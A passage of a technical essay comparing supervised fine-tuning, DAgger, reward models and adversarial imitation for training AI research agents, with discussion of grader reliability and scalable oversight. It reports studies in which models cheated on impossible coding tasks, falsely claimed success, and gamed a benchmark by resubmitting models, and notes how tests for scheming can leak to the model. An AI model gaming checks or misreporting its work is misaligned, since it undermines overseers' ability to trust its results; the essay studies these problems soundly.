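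Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) give direct evidence of drift in software agents in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*. They took two student models trained on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's trajectories and ran both students and Claude repeatedly on the same ten tasks. They then turned the history up to each turn into a list of numbers and measured how far the students' histories were from Claude's. The distance dipped until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30 and then kept rising. Claude's own runs stayed close to one another.

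Compounding error is therefore a realistic worry for an agent that works over many turns and can't fully copy its teacher. It is a weaker objection to SFT when the answers are short or the student is as capable as the teacher.

### Correction without rewards

RL deals with covariate shift because the model trains on its own attempts. But an expert can also correct those attempts without scoring them.

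Lauffer and colleagues let the student work for a random number of turns, up to 30, and then the teacher took over and finished the task. They kept the runs that passed the tests and masked the student's turns, so that the student learned only from the teacher's. A 32-billion-parameter student trained on 3,000 ordinary demonstrations resolved 36.0% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified. With 961 ordinary demonstrations and 961 takeovers, it resolved 39.0%. Adding about a thousand more ordinary demonstrations raised this to 40.0%. When they stopped masking the student's turns, its score fell to 31.8%, barely above the 31.2% it started from.

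Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, stay closer to the original method. At each turn, either the student or the teacher, chosen at random, acts, and the teacher acts less often as training goes on. The student trains on the action the teacher would take at every turn, including turns where the student acts. They compared this with several alternatives, including on-policy distillation, in which the student works alone and the teacher rates each token the student writes by how likely the teacher would have been to write it.

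| Training | 4B student, issues resolved | 8B student, issues resolved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| GRPO | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| SFT | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| DAgger | 27.3% | 29.8% |

Li and colleagues also measured how far the smaller student's choices diverged from the teacher's during the student's own runs. With SFT, the divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to 0.126 as training continued. With DAgger, it stayed near 0.10. The SFT student was getting worse at imitating the teacher in the situations that mattered, those it reached in its own runs, even though it was training on more of the teacher's work.

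The GRPO rows are weak evidence against RL because GRPO had 293 training tasks, compared with 2,338 for the other methods, and started from models that rarely succeeded. A fairer test would apply GRPO after SFT. But the DAgger rows show that a model can benefit from training on situations its own actions lead to, without any reward. Compounding error is therefore a reason to use on-policy data, with or without RL.

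DAgger's drawback is that it needs an expert to say what the agent should have done at every turn. A stronger model that is good at the task can supply thousands of these corrections cheaply. But if only a senior researcher can judge, they must answer forty questions for a forty-turn trajectory, many of them about confused situations they would never have got into themselves.

### Good demonstrations of unequal quality

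The bound in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* assumed an expert who always acts the same way. Real demonstrators vary, which makes them harder to imitate. Reducing the guaranteed gap between imitator and expert tenfold takes ten times as many demonstrations if the expert is consistent, but can take a hundred times as many if the expert varies, because the gap then shrinks only with the square root of the number of demonstrations.

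Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal*, build on this result to compare two kinds of training:

- **Verifier-free training** uses n correct solutions from an expert, without scores. SFT is the usual example.
- **Verifier-based training** uses n of the model's own attempts, each with a true score, and no expert solutions. RL on test results is an example, and so is training a verifier to choose among attempts.

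Their scoring rule rewards speed as well as success. The model has a budget of H tokens. It earns nothing until it reaches a correct solution, then one point for every token left. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, a solution after 300 earns 700 points and one after 900 earns 100.

Their result depends on two properties of the starting model. The first is heterogeneity, which means that its routes to a solution differ a lot in how well they score:

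σ² = Σₕ E[Var(Q(sₕ, aₕ))]

Here sₕ is the text so far, aₕ is the next token, and Q is the total score the expert could expect to earn after that token. The variance is over the tokens the model might write. If the choice of token makes little difference to the score, σ² is small.

The other property is anti-concentration, which means that the model beats its own average by a clear margin reasonably often:

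P(r(τ) ≥ E[r(τ)] + σ√κ) ≥ c

Here r(τ) is the score of an attempt τ, κ limits how far the expert may differ from the starting model, and c is a fixed probability above zero. Without such attempts, RL would have nothing better than average to reinforce.

When σ is of the same order as H and the model is anti-concentrated, Setlur and colleagues prove that

J(verifier-based) − J(verifier-free) ≥ roughly H/√n

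where "roughly" hides constants and logarithms. Compared with the best expert allowed, verifier-free training can fall short by about H/√n, while their verifier-based method falls short by at most about H/n. If H and n are both 10,000, these come to 100 and 1. If developers increase the data in step with the token budget, the gap grows with the square root of the budget.

Suppose some demonstrators go straight to the reworded test questions, others open a dozen irrelevant results first, and all of them choose a good experiment. Imitation gives the model no signal that the direct route is better, so it learns to open irrelevant results about as often as the demonstrators did. Training on a reward that also penalises length would teach it to prefer the direct route.

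The theorem is a worst-case result. For any imitation method, some expert is this hard to copy, but many experts may be easier. The theorem also assumes that the expert stays fairly close to the starting model. This assumption suits demonstrations that developers make by filtering a model's own attempts. It fits less well when a teacher demonstrates tasks the student could never have solved, which is where SFT has its clearest advantage.

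### Experiments with and without a verifier

Setlur and colleagues ran full RL only on an artificial task, in which a small model had to produce a hidden sequence of five tokens somewhere in its output. As the token budget grew, the SFT model fell further behind the expert. The RL model nearly matched the expert until the budget became very large, when its learned verifier grew less accurate.

The mathematics experiments used Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. The verifier-free version trained on chains of several wrong solutions followed by a right one, to learn to revise its work. The verifier-based version used best-of-N, where the model makes N separate attempts and a trained verifier picks one. Best-of-N reached the same accuracy as the verifier-free version with about an eighth of the tokens at test time, or about a sixth of the training data. It also beat s1, a 32-billion-parameter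 model trained on reasoning written by Google's Gemini, when both used the same number of tokens.

Best-of-N uses the verifier when the model answers a question and doesn't change the model's weights. Setlur and colleagues liken it to the first few rounds of RL, and say that full RL would have taken too much compute at these lengths. The mathematics results therefore show that having a verifier helps, but not that RL would train the same ability into the model.

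SFT outperformed RL when heterogeneity was low, both on the artificial task and on the mathematics problems where the model's attempts varied least. This may help explain why RL added so little in Sagtani and Garg's experiment, where one program wrote all the demonstrations and the model often got the same score on every attempt.

Choosing experiments probably does involve plenty of variety, since good researchers work in different ways, but the true score is missing. In the theorem, verifier-based training receives n correct scores with no extra effort, but on a task like this those scores are the hardest thing to get.

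### Why a reward model cannot add information

When no verifier exists, developers can train a reward model, which learns from human judgements to score the policy's new attempts. Swamy and colleagues study data made up of pairs of answers, with a record of which one a person preferred. They ask why training a reward model on these pairs should help, when developers can train the policy on them directly, as DPO does.

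The two-stage method seems to have no source of knowledge that DPO lacks. The reward model is trained on the same preferences as DPO, and its scores for new attempts involve no new human opinions. Processing data can't create information about its source, a basic result in information theory called the data processing inequality. Training a reward model can therefore lose some of the information in people's preferences, but it can't add to it.

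This puzzle arises only when a learned grader replaces a test suite or an expert. Running tests on a new attempt, or asking an expert to judge it, provides information that was not in the training data.

Swamy and colleagues then prove that, under ideal conditions, the two methods give the same result. Suppose that every reward model scores an answer y by the log probability that some policy gives it:

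r(y) = log π(y)

Each policy π then has a matching reward model, r(y) = log π(y). Let π̂ be the policy whose reward model fits the preferences best. The second stage looks for the policy that maximizes average reward plus a bonus for variety. The solution gives each answer a probability proportional to exp(r(y)). Since r(y) = log π̂(y), that probability is π̂(y), so RL finds in two stages the same policy that direct training would have found.

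A second theorem extends this to RL with a penalty for drifting from the starting model and proves that this form of RL matches DPO. Both theorems assume perfect optimisation and reward models that cover exactly the same possibilities as the policies.

Some developers extend SFT by treating the model's own attempts as bad examples and the demonstrations as good ones. Swamy and colleagues prove in a third theorem that, for a simple version of this method, the average update is the same as in ordinary SFT. The extra term is equivalent to giving every attempt the same reward, which teaches the model nothing.

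### Testing rival explanations

In practice the two-stage method often does better. Swamy and colleagues compared the two methods on summarisation, using the same starting model, human preferences and DPO loss for both. In the two-stage version, the model wrote 25 summaries of each text, the reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new training pair. With GPT-4o as the judge, the two-stage version's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher. The lead stayed about the same when they used less preference data.

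They then looked for the cause:

| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The two-stage method gets more training | Give direct training a second pass | Two-stage training stayed ahead |
| It keeps the model closer to its starting point | Use the same penalty for both methods | The gap remained |
| Extra samples make the optimisation easier | Nearly triple the number of texts | Almost no further gain |
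| Reward models make better use of varied data | Use only summaries from one model | A round of two-stage training still improved the directly trained model |
| Reward models cope better with unfamiliar answers | Compare them with policies used as graders | They were better on familiar answers too, so the cause was still unclear |

The remaining explanation is a generation-verification gap, meaning that checking an answer is easier than producing one. In Swamy and colleagues' example of a maze, a model learning to check routes only has to learn that good ones reach the exit without going through walls, but to produce a route it has to know which way to turn at every junction.

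If checking is simpler, the preferences may be enough to learn a good reward model but not a good policy directly. RL then has to search only the policies that are the best possible for some simple reward model, while direct training has to search all policies. A further theorem shows that, under ideal conditions, two-stage training gives the same answer as direct training restricted to this smaller set. The reward model helps by ruling out policies that are not the best under any simple standard of quality. It adds no information about people's preferences.

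Summaries seem to be easier to check than to write. Reward models much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries about as well as reward models as large as the policy.

If the explanation is right, the two-stage method's advantage should disappear when checking becomes as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways. They first limited summaries to two words, which makes writing one about as simple as judging it, and the advantage shrank to about one point at most. They then returned to ordinary summaries but scored them with ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a summary's wording appears, in the same order, in a reference summary written by a person. A grader has to know the reference to check a summary this way, and anyone who knows the reference can copy it. Two-stage training brought no improvement on this test, although a second pass of direct training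 brought a small one.

These results fit the explanation well, but they don't prove it. Two-word summaries leave any method less room to improve, and a reward model trained on ROUGE-L scores may have been inaccurate. All the experiments used one kind of task and one family of fairly small models.

### Whether judgement is easier to check than to exercise

The 10-to-12-point gain on summarisation shows that a reward model can help on a task with no answer key. Readers can often recognise a good summary even if they couldn't have written it. The argument for training on rewards depends on how much easier it is to recognise good work than to produce it.

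For some decisions, judging a choice may be almost as hard as making it. To see that testing the old model on the reworded questions is the best choice, a grader has to notice that two things changed at once and that nobody has tried the old model on the new wording. That is most of the reasoning the agent needed to make the choice. By contrast, a test suite can check a bug fix without containing any information about how to write one.

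The low agreement among researchers in *TASTE* also suggests that proposals are hard to check, but writing a good one may be harder still. To measure the gap, someone would have to compare how many expert judgements a model needs to recognise good proposals with how many demonstrations it needs to write them.

Swamy and colleagues also expect rewards to have a larger advantage over imitation on agent tasks that need long-range planning, though they did not test this. Their explanation gives reason to expect a large advantage on a research project because it needs a lot of planning, but a small one because it is hard to check.

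The case for RL on judgement tasks therefore depends on where the scores come from. If experts score the agent's new attempts, they add information that the demonstrations didn't contain, and RL can use it even if judging the work is as hard as doing it. If the scores come from a reward model trained on existing judgements, these experiments give a reason to expect an advantage from RL only where good work is easier to recognise than to produce.

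## The case that demonstrations move the grader problem without solving it

SFT needs no scores during training, but a team still has to tell good work from bad to choose the trajectories, decide when to stop training, and find out whether the model has improved. A team that can't judge proposed experiments well enough to reward them may struggle with all three.

### Where the grader comes back

Suppose a team has collected 1,000 attempts at choosing an experiment and wants to pick the ones worth imitating. Since the task has no known answers, it has to rely on somebody's opinion. The team could instead hire one excellent researcher and keep everything that person writes, but then it has to judge researchers rather than trajectories. Trusting a researcher's record means evaluating the process that produced the work rather than the work itself, a distinction Joe Carlsmith draws in an April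 2025 essay on automating alignment research. He notes that people usually mix the two kinds of evaluation.

Deciding when to stop training is hard because the training loss keeps falling as the model copies its demonstrations more closely. The loss on demonstrations held back from training is a better guide, but it only covers situations the demonstrators reached. Li and colleagues could see their SFT student drifting from the teacher in its own runs because the teacher was a model they could consult at every turn. If the teacher is a senior researcher, the same check takes up the time the team was trying to save.

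Measuring improvement takes many expert verdicts. Suppose fine-tuning raises a model's accuracy at picking the better of two research proposals from 60% to 65%. On a test of 92 pairs, the size of *TASTE*, the margin of error is about ten points either way, so a five-point gain could easily be noise. Reducing the margin to 2.5 points would take about 1,500 pairs.

Demonstrations do make the grader problem smaller, because SFT needs much less grading than RL. At ten minutes per trajectory, one person would have needed more than eight years to grade Ye and Benton's RL run, but could grade 1,000 trajectories for SFT in 167 hours, about a month of full-time work. Graders can also finish before training starts, discuss difficult cases and change their minds. However, the model can still learn any mistakes they make.

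### The filter as a reward

Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, show that SFT on filtered data is an approximate form of RL in which the filter supplies the reward. The argument starts from the RL objective, the average reward of the model's own trajectories:

J(θ) = E[R(τ)], with τ drawn from p

Here p(τ) is the probability that the model in training gives to trajectory τ, and R(τ) is the reward. In SFT, though, the trajectories come from someone else, such as a person or a stronger model. Call this source the reference policy, and let π₀(τ) be the probability that it produces τ. Weighting each of its trajectories by how much more often the model would produce it gives the same objective:

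J(θ) = E₀[(p(τ) / π₀(τ)) · R(τ)]

E₀ is an average over the reference policy's trajectories. This step is exact as long as the reference policy could have produced anything the model can. The next step uses the fact that x ≥ 1 + log x for every positive x. With the ratio p/π₀ as x, and rewards that are never negative,

J(θ) ≥ E₀[R(τ) · log p(τ)] + constant

The constant contains every term that doesn't depend on the model's weights. These terms include the probabilities of tool outputs, so the argument still works with masking.

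Suppose the reward is 1 for a trajectory the filter keeps and 0 for one it discards. The discarded trajectories drop out, leaving the average log probability of the kept ones, multiplied by the share kept. This is the SFT loss, apart from that multiplier and a minus sign. Lowering the loss therefore raises a lower bound on the RL objective, in which the filter determines the reward.

For trajectories the filter keeps, the bound is exact only where the model matches the reference policy. If the model is five times as likely as the reference policy to produce a trajectory, the trajectory's true weight is 5, but the bound counts only 1 + log 5, or about 2.6. At ten times as likely, it counts about 3.3. As the model concentrates on what the filter accepts, SFT counts a smaller and smaller fraction of the true weight.

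Qin and Springenberg illustrate the effect with a choice between two levers. The right lever always earns a reward and the left one earns one half the time. The reference policy pulls each equally often, so after filtering, the data contains twice as many right pulls as left. A model trained on this data pulls the right lever two thirds of the time and earns 5/6 of the possible reward. It never learns to pull only the right lever, because the filter has removed the failures that would have shown that the left one is unreliable.

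Their variant, importance-weighted SFT, weights each kept trajectory's loss by q(τ)/π₀(τ), where q is a recent copy of the model in training. Trajectories that the model has become more likely to produce count for more. If each round of training finishes before q is updated, the probability of pulling the right lever goes from 1/2 to 2/3, then 4/5, then 8/9, and approaches 1. In practice, the method limits the weights because very large ones make training unstable.

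The variant scored 66.7% on AIME 2024, a competition mathematics test, after training on 1,000 worked solutions to mathematics and science problems. Ordinary SFT on the same data scored 56.7%, a difference of three problems out of 30. The two methods did about equally well on a larger mathematics test.

The weighted variant makes fuller use of the filter without improving it. In the lever example, each round multiplies a choice's probability by its pass rate, so the model ends up with whichever choice passes most often. If reviewers approve a persuasive but uninformative experiment more often than a good one, the weighted variant would learn to propose the uninformative one almost every time, while ordinary SFT would stop at the mixture in the data. The looser bound of ordinary SFT therefore gives a team some protection when it doubts its filter.

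### What a filter lets through

Suppose that 200 of the team's 1,000 trajectories show good judgement. The table shows what the model would imitate under different filters.

| Filter | Good kept | Bad kept | Total kept | Share good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 800 | 1,000 | 20% |
| Keeps 90% of good, 30% of bad | 180 | 240 | 420 | 43% |
| Keeps all good, 30% of bad | 200 | 240 | 440 | 45% |
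| Keeps 90% of good, 5% of bad | 180 | 40 | 220 | 82% |

If 200 of 1,000 trajectories are good, a filter that keeps 90% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones produces a set that is 43% good. Keeping the other 20 good trajectories would raise that only to 45%. Rejecting more of the bad ones helps much more, because there are four times as many of them to begin with. This matters even more when good work is rare. If only 50 of the 1,000 were good, reducing the share of bad trajectories kept from 30% to 5% would raise the proportion of good ones in the filtered set from 14% to 49%.

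To get from 30% to 5%, the reviewers have to recognise five of every six bad trajectories they had been letting through. They may not be able to do that on a judgement task, given how little the researchers in *TASTE* agreed before discussion.

The team might collect more data instead. Ten times as many trajectories would give it 1,800 good ones and 2,400 bad ones, so the share of good ones would still be 43%. Whether the extra data helps depends on what kind of mistakes the reviewers make.

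Suppose all the trajectories cover the running example, where the good choice is to test the old model on the reworded questions. If the reviewers make random mistakes, the 240 bad trajectories might be spread over six poor experiments, with about 40 for each. The good choice would then be the most common, with 180. Chance could hide this in a small sample, but it becomes clear with more data, and an agent set to take its most probable option will choose well.

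Now suppose that the reviewers all tend to overrate ambitious proposals, and that all 240 bad trajectories propose retraining on half of the new data. The bad choice is now the most common, and more data would only reinforce it, because extra data averages out random errors but not systematic ones. Even with random errors, an agent that samples from its learned probabilities, instead of taking the most probable option, would still choose badly 57% of the time.

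Adding reviewers has the same limitation. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) asked 25 researchers in natural language processing which of two research ideas had worked better in published experiments. Five researchers with relevant backgrounds judged each of 45 pairs, which were chosen to be challenging. The majority was right on 48.9% of the pairs, about the same as chance.

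Individual researchers agreed with the majority 75.1% of the time, slightly more than chance would predict. Each person's own vote counts towards the majority, so even five people tossing coins would each match their group's majority 69% of the time. The researchers' agreement was also no sign that they were right.

Language models used as graders can also share leanings, as those in *TASTE* did. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that language models reviewing papers focus too much on technical validity and too little on novelty, compared with expert reviewers. A filter built on such a model would tend to keep sound but unoriginal experiments, however many trajectories it processed.

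### When approval doesn't show correctness

Bowkis and colleagues argue that even experts make systematic errors of this kind on some tasks in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as intended. They worry that AI agents doing this research will produce convincing but mistaken evidence that a new model is safe. On such tasks, an expert's approval shows that the work is persuasive but not that it is correct.

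One of their examples is the luminiferous aether, which most 19th-century physicists believed carried light. If a panel of leading physicists in 1880 had filtered trajectories of physics research, it would probably have kept many that assumed the aether existed. Physicists corrected the mistake because of an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's work in 1905. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment researchers can't count on such a correction, because developers might release a dangerous model before anyone discovers that its safety assessment was wrong.

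Filtering also changes the mix of mistakes in the data. Suppose that half of the 800 bad trajectories have obvious faults and half have subtle ones. If reviewers let through 5% of the obvious cases and 55% of the subtle ones, they keep 20 and 220 respectively, the same total of 240 as before. The share of bad trajectories with subtle faults rises from 50% to 92%. A second review by the same people helps only if they missed those faults by chance.

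Training on human approval adds to this effect through what Bowkis and colleagues call optimisation pressure. The agent learns to avoid the mistakes that reviewers catch, so more of its remaining mistakes are ones they miss. SFT on a single filtered dataset applies this pressure once, while RL and repeated filtering of the model's own attempts apply it throughout training.

Reviewers may also miss agents' errors because a human researcher would be unlikely to make them. For example, an agent building a test of whether a model secretly pursues its own aims might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test to the model. Agents that share weights and training data may also repeat one another's mistakes. If a stronger model writes the demonstrations, its unfamiliar errors can pass into the training data, whereas a person's errors would at least be of a familiar kind.

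Some evidence suggests that models present bad work as good. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests on impossible coding tasks in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. They acknowledge that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch. They predict that errors will become harder to catch on more difficult tasks, so these figures support their prediction only indirectly.

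### Generalisation and scalable oversight

If human approval is too unreliable to train on, Bowkis and colleagues see two approaches left. One is generalisation, which means training the agent on related tasks that are easier to check and relying on the skill to carry over. For example, developers might want an agent to design experiments that reveal whether a model is honest. They could train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests, which have known answers. Both tasks draw on an understanding of why models behave as they do.

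An agent trained this way can be no better than the tests. If the tests measure honesty badly, the agent learns to predict bad measurements. The developers also can't tell whether the skill has carried over to designing experiments unless they can grade those experiments, which they couldn't do in the first place. They would need either a theory of generalisation good enough to predict the result or a better way to grade the original task.

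Models' progress in fuzzy areas such as writing is only weak evidence against this pessimistic view. Bowkis and colleagues argue that people can judge writing reliably, so developers can train on human feedback directly. Models could therefore write well without their skill carrying over to tasks that people judge badly.

The other approach is scalable oversight, which aims to help people evaluate work they could not evaluate unaided. One method is to break a hard question into easier ones. In the running example, a reviewer could ask whether the team reworded the test questions on the day of the training run, and whether anyone had tried the old model on the new wording. Both questions have definite answers, but the reviewer would still have to judge how much the team would learn from each possible experiment. Breaking up the task helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, and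 nobody knows how often this is true in alignment research.

Combining the answers is also hard. If ten studies each suggested that a model is safe, and each had an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that all ten were wrong would be one in ten billion. But if all ten depend on the same theory of how models behave, and that theory has a 5% chance of being false, the chance that they all fail is at least 5%. Bowkis and colleagues say that existing methods of scalable oversight have no satisfactory way to account for such dependence.

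Developers could also select and train their reviewers more carefully, or have them discuss their disagreements in a structured way. Bowkis and colleagues expect such measures to help but not to be enough. Discussion raised agreement among the researchers in *TASTE*, but that doesn't necessarily mean their judgements became more accurate.

### Checking judgement against later results

Carlsmith is more hopeful about much of this research. He distinguishes work that people can measure with a single number, "normal science", and conceptual research. Normal science includes questions such as which experiment to try next. These questions are fuzzy, but later experiments provide evidence about the answers, and scientists have a fairly good record of judging such work. Carlsmith worries more about conceptual research, such as designing an overall safety strategy, where people can do little except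 think and argue. On this view, the running example can be graded, but only after later experiments provide the evidence.

A forecast is the easiest check of this kind. Before the experiment, the agent states how likely the old model is to score about 58% on the reworded questions, and the team scores the forecast when the result comes in. This takes almost no extra work because the team was going to run the experiment anyway. But it tests the agent's prediction, not its choice of experiment. An agent rewarded for accurate forecasts would do best by proposing experiments with predictable results, which are the least informative.

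Wen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs of research ideas, each labelled with the idea that had worked better. Fine-tuning raised accuracy from about 51% to 77% on 1,585 test pairs, each of which included at least one idea published after the model's knowledge cut-off. On 45 pairs that experts also judged, a system combining the fine-tuned model with a search of earlier papers scored 64.4%, compared with 48.9% for the experts' majority vote.

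This is good evidence that SFT can teach one kind of research judgement, possibly beyond the level of the experts available. The labels came from experiments, so the model didn't have to learn the experts' errors. But it learned to choose between two ideas that someone else had written, which is only part of what an agent needs to do.

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) reports a similar result with a much smaller model. After SFT on the outcomes of language-processing benchmarks, an 8-billion-parameter model picked the better idea 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. But on recent papers from other fields, its accuracy fell to 45.7%, about level with GPT-5's. Both studies count an answer as correct only if the model picks the better idea in both orders of presentation, so random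 guessing would score about 25%.

Filtering by outcome tests the verdict but not the reasoning behind it. Wen and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 write out its reasoning, kept only the attempts that reached the right verdict, and trained a model on those. The model scored 48%, slightly lower than before training. Because there were only two options, even worthless reasoning would lead to the right verdict about half the time, so the filter probably kept a lot of it.

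RL on outcomes can have a similar problem. One of Mule and colleagues' RL-trained models reached 71.4%, but its explanations often became superficial remarks, such as a claim that one idea was "more recent" when neither description gave a date. Superficial reasoning matters more for an agent, because its reasoning determines which files it opens and which facts it checks.

Citations are another late signal, and a plentiful one. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) built 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and period, and used RL to train models to predict which paper in each pair had more citations. Their 30-billion-parameter model reached 82.7% accuracy, up from 69.7% before training, and did equally well on papers published after the training period. But citations measure how much other researchers take up a paper, not whether it is correct, so papers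 that assumed the aether existed might have scored well in 1880.

Most late checks take a lot of work unless someone else has already run the experiments. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), 43 expert researchers carried out randomly assigned research ideas, some written by experts and some by a language model. Once reviewers could see the results, their scores fell significantly more for the model's ideas than for the experts' on every measure. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports that overall scores fell by 1.98 points for the model's ideas and 0.63 for the experts'. Before the work began, reviewers gave the model's ideas 6.00 for expected effectiveness and the experts' ideas 4.83. Afterwards, the effectiveness scores were 4.13 for the model's ideas and 4.78 for the experts', which was not a significant difference.

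A team that filtered the ideas by expected effectiveness would have favoured the model's ideas, and it took the work of 43 researchers to show that this preference was unfounded. Carlsmith adds that training on long-delayed outcomes is slow and provides few examples.

Late checks also can't show what other experiments would have found. If the team in the running example tests the old model, it doesn't learn whether a second random seed would have shown more. Luck affects the outcome too, since even a well-chosen experiment can be inconclusive. A researcher would need many comparable decisions to separate judgement from luck, and most teams don't make enough.

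Bowkis and colleagues recommend testing an agent on finished research projects by giving it a project's notes, code and intermediate documents and comparing how well it continues the work with how well people do. Such tests would show whether training had helped on past projects, but they can't settle cases where people would learn the true answer only after a dangerous model had been released.

### Automated researchers with a benchmark to aim at

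An August 2026 study from Anthropic's fellows programme shows how much easier the problem becomes when a grader already exists. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked AI agents to reduce ten known faults in other models, including deception, flattery and susceptibility to disguised harmful requests.

In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Sonnet 5 could write training data but not change the training method. It tried more than 50 solutions over about 60 hours. The best one used about 2,400 examples built from simple templates and public datasets, and it closed 65% of the safety gap on an automated audit covering all ten faults. The released version of Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%.

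Published training pipelines for open models use between a hundred and a thousand times as much alignment data as this small dataset. But the comparison makes the small dataset look better than it should, because it had to address only ten faults and the early model had already received some alignment training. The winning attempt was also chosen from many using a noisy measure, which tends to inflate its score.

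The audit was itself a grader, so the result does not show that a few thousand good examples can replace an expert one. The agent used the audit's scores to judge which dataset to keep, whether further attempts were still helping, and whether the model had improved. These are all the jobs that the critics of SFT point to. Chen and colleagues contrast their work with the tasks that worry Bowkis and colleagues, because in their work a benchmark, "not a fallible human", determines whether a fix works.

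People still had to decide what the benchmarks should measure. In the main experiments, which used small open models, Chen and colleagues inspected about 25 examples and 25 model responses by hand before accepting each benchmark. When agents worked against only one benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise, so the main experiments used three to five benchmarks for each fault and kept another hidden.

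Even this careful system missed declines in instruction-following. Scores fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases, but the check for lost abilities passed them all because its samples were too small to detect drops of less than about 11 to 13 points. The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model to try for a higher score by chance.

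The comparison with people is particularly relevant to research judgement. Chen and colleagues collected ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, covering seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no clear difference. But the safety researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents tried about 150 methods for each fault.

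The agents could therefore succeed without an especially good sense of which method to try first. Each attempt needed only about 30 minutes of training on one processor and then received a score. The team in the running example has budget for only one experiment, so it can't replace judgement with search.

Chen and colleagues expect the same difficulty with faults that appear only when agents work for days, because each test would be slow and expensive. They suggest training models to predict which experiments are worth running, building on the work of Wen and colleagues. Their agents would have no target to optimize for if a fault were too new or too rare to have a benchmark.

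## The case that a grader can be learned from the demonstrations

A team with no benchmark may still have a few thousand examples of expert work. Besides using these for SFT, the team could train a grader on them to recognise expert work, then run RL against it. If this worked, the team would get the advantages of RL without defining good work or paying experts to score new attempts.

### Inferring a reward from behaviour

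Inverse reinforcement learning starts from expert behaviour and looks for a reward under which that behaviour would be close to optimal. Suppose a researcher always checks whether a test has changed before examining the training data. A reward for first ruling out the explanations that are quickest to check would explain this, but so would a reward for avoiding work on the data, or a reward of zero for everything, under which all choices are equally good. Because the same behaviour fits many rewards, each method has to add its own condition for choosing among them.

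The adversarial form looks for a reward that separates the expert's work from the model's. It trains a critic, a second model that estimates the probability D(y) that a piece of work y came from the expert. (This is a different kind of critic from the one that GRPO does away with, which predicts scores.) Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019), in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, write the critic's objective in a form that for whole answers comes to

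E_expert[log D(y)] + E_model[log(1 − D(y))]

Training the critic makes this sum as large as possible. RL then rewards the model for work with a high D, so the model learns to produce work that the critic classifies as the expert's. The critic then trains again on the model's new attempts, and the two keep alternating.

An ideal critic would give y the score ρ(y) / (ρ(y) + π(y)), as Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) explain in *Right in the Right Way*. Here ρ(y) and π(y) are the probabilities that the expert and the model produce y. In the running example, the scores might look like this:

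| Proposed experiment | Experts choose it | Model chooses it | Critic's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test the old model on the reworded questions | 60% | 20% | 0.75 |
| Repeat run 14 with a second random seed | 30% | 30% | 0.50 |
| Retrain on half of the new data | 10% | 50% | 0.17 |

RL would make the first proposal more common and the third less common. Once the model's choices match the experts' 60%, 30% and 10%, every score is 0.5, so training stops changing the model. Ideal training of this kind therefore reproduces the experts' whole mixture of choices, including the weaker ones.

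The model trains on its own attempts, which SFT doesn't allow, and the critic can credit a good proposal that no demonstrator made. But like the reward models that Swamy and colleagues studied, the critic adds no new expert opinion, so any gain must come from training on those attempts or from a generation-verification gap.

### RARO step by step

*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) applies this idea to language models that reason before they answer. Its method, RARO (Relativistic Adversarial Reasoning Optimization), needs only questions and experts' final answers, not the reasoning behind them.

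Missing reasoning is a problem for SFT. To make an expert's answer more likely, training would have to consider every line of reasoning that could lead to it:

π(a | q) = Σ π(a, z | q), summed over all z

Here q is the question, a is the answer and z is a line of reasoning. There are far too many possible lines of reasoning to add up, so RARO instead looks for a reward r(a, q) such that a model trained on it would give the experts' answers the highest possible probability.

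**The policy.** For RL with a KL penalty of weight β, the best policy has a known form, in which π₀ is the starting model:

π*(a | q) = π₀(a | q) · exp(r(a, q) / β) / Z(q)

Z(q) makes the probabilities add up to 1. To prove that π* maximizes the objective, Cai and colleagues rewrite the objective as −β · KL(π ‖ π*) plus a term that doesn't depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is largest when π equals π*. Suppose the starting model gives a good proposal a probability of 10% and a poor one 30%, their rewards are 0.9 and 0.4, and β is 0.25. The difference in reward multiplies the good proposal's probability relative to the poor one's by exp(2), or about 7.4, which makes the good proposal about 2.5 times as likely as the poor one.

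**The critic.** Cai and colleagues put this formula into the log probability of the experts' answers and work out how it changes with the critic's weights:

∇L = (1/β) · (E_expert[∇r] − E_model[∇r])

The second term comes from Z(q), which sums over every answer the model might give. Each update raises the reward for experts' answers and lowers it for the model's. If the two kinds of answer have the same distribution, the terms cancel. The exact formula requires answers from a model that has finished training on the current reward, but RARO uses the current model's answers as an approximation.

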